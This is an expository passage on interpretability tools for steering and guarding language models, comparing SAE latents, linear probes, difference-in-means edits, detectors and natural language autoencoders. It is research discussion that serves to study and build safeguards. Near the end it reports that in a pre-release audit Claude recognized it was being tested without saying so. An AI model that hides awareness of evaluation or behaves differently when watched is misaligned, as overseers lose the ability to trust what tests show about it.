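Features built from groups of neurons may work better than SAE features. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) builds each feature from a few neurons that tend to be active together. On Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these features steered the models better than SAE features did, and better than difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it.

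### Doing without a dictionary

Difference-in-means and linear probes need labelled examples but no dictionary. In the Google DeepMind study by Smith and colleagues, a linear probe beat SAE latents at detecting harmful intent. The test included requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a harmful prompt in capital letters, so the probe could not have succeeded just by recognizing dangerous words.

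After this result and similar ones from other groups, the DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority. It argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should be easier to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods. The team did not give up on SAEs, and it listed suppression in image generators among the promising signs. Two of the authors, McDougall and Conmy, later helped release the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries.

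A probe can replace the trigger in a guardrail, but Smith and colleagues did not test whether it could replace the edit. They cite a negative result on steering from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues that measures how well a method adds a concept to a model's answers. Plain prompting did best, and SAE latents were not competitive with simpler methods.

Later work suggests that poor choices of latent explain part of that gap. Wang, Hu and colleagues more than doubled steering scores by keeping only latents with a large effect on the output, and Assogba and colleagues got better protection against jailbreaks with SAE latents than with a direct edit. A latent's description is not enough to make that choice. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, gives an example from May 2026 in which a model has to name the colour of grass. Two features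 respond to the word "green" in similar passages and promote similar words, but have different effects on the model. (They come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE.)

The evidence against SAE steering is weaker than it was in early 2025, but none of the results show that an SAE is necessary. For an operator who already has good labelled examples, a direct edit takes less work to try first.

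Direct edits have their own difficulty, because their effects can change unexpectedly when their strength changes or when they are combined. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks depending on how strongly it is applied, and two vectors that each steer toward one task but, when added together, steer toward an unrelated one. An operator who has tested a latent at 20% of its value therefore can't assume that setting it to 50% has a weaker version of the same effect, or that two edits tested separately will work together. But Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the experiment shows that such effects are possible, not how often they happen with SAE latents.

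### Reading latents without editing them

A guardrail can also use latents only for detection and leave the activations unchanged, as Fang and colleagues' NExT-Guard does when it halts an answer. This approach needs no strong negative clamp, and a false alarm can't corrupt the model's computation. Polysemantic latents also do less harm because a detector can combine many latents before it acts.

Labels also help here. Härle and colleagues built decision trees to classify texts from SAE latents and counted the nodes each tree needed to reach an F1 score of 0.9. Trees using the reserved latent needed up to 98% fewer nodes than trees using an unlabelled SAE.

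When a detector fires, it has to stop the model or make it start again with an instruction to avoid the topic, so the user loses the answer. The detector therefore has to be accurate, because a false alarm discards a harmless answer. Aswal and Hudelot's eight-latent rule still blocked about a fifth of harmless prompts. If labelled examples are available, Smith and colleagues' results support using a linear probe, which also needs almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the activation.

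### Finding concepts nobody listed

The best argument for keeping SAEs is that labels and probes can only find what someone already thought to look for. Smith and colleagues took their harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, and the SAE latents that best separated the two sets revealed differences in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. A probe could have relied on these differences without anyone noticing. They removed these differences before the comparison, so the SAE may have helped the probe generalize. They add that, with more time, they could plausibly have found the differences without an SAE.

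Anthropic used SAE latents to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, comparing pairs of prompts to isolate the relevant latents. In June 2026, its researchers reported that even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of active latents, because an SAE produces a separate code for every token, and that many of these latents concern syntax or particular words. The researchers tried averaging the residual stream over a whole conversation turn before encoding it. This shortens the list of latents for a human reader, but a guardrail that has to edit individual tokens would still need an ordinary SAE.

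Natural language autoencoders are also an alternative to SAEs in this role. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In the same audit, the descriptions revealed cases in which Claude recognized it was being tested but did not mention it. These descriptions are easier to read than a list of latents, but they give an operator no latent to turn down.

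A guardrail can use one tool to find unwanted concepts and another to suppress them. An operator could search an ordinary SAE's latents for concepts that nobody had listed, collect labelled examples of each, and train a probe or a labelled latent to suppress it.
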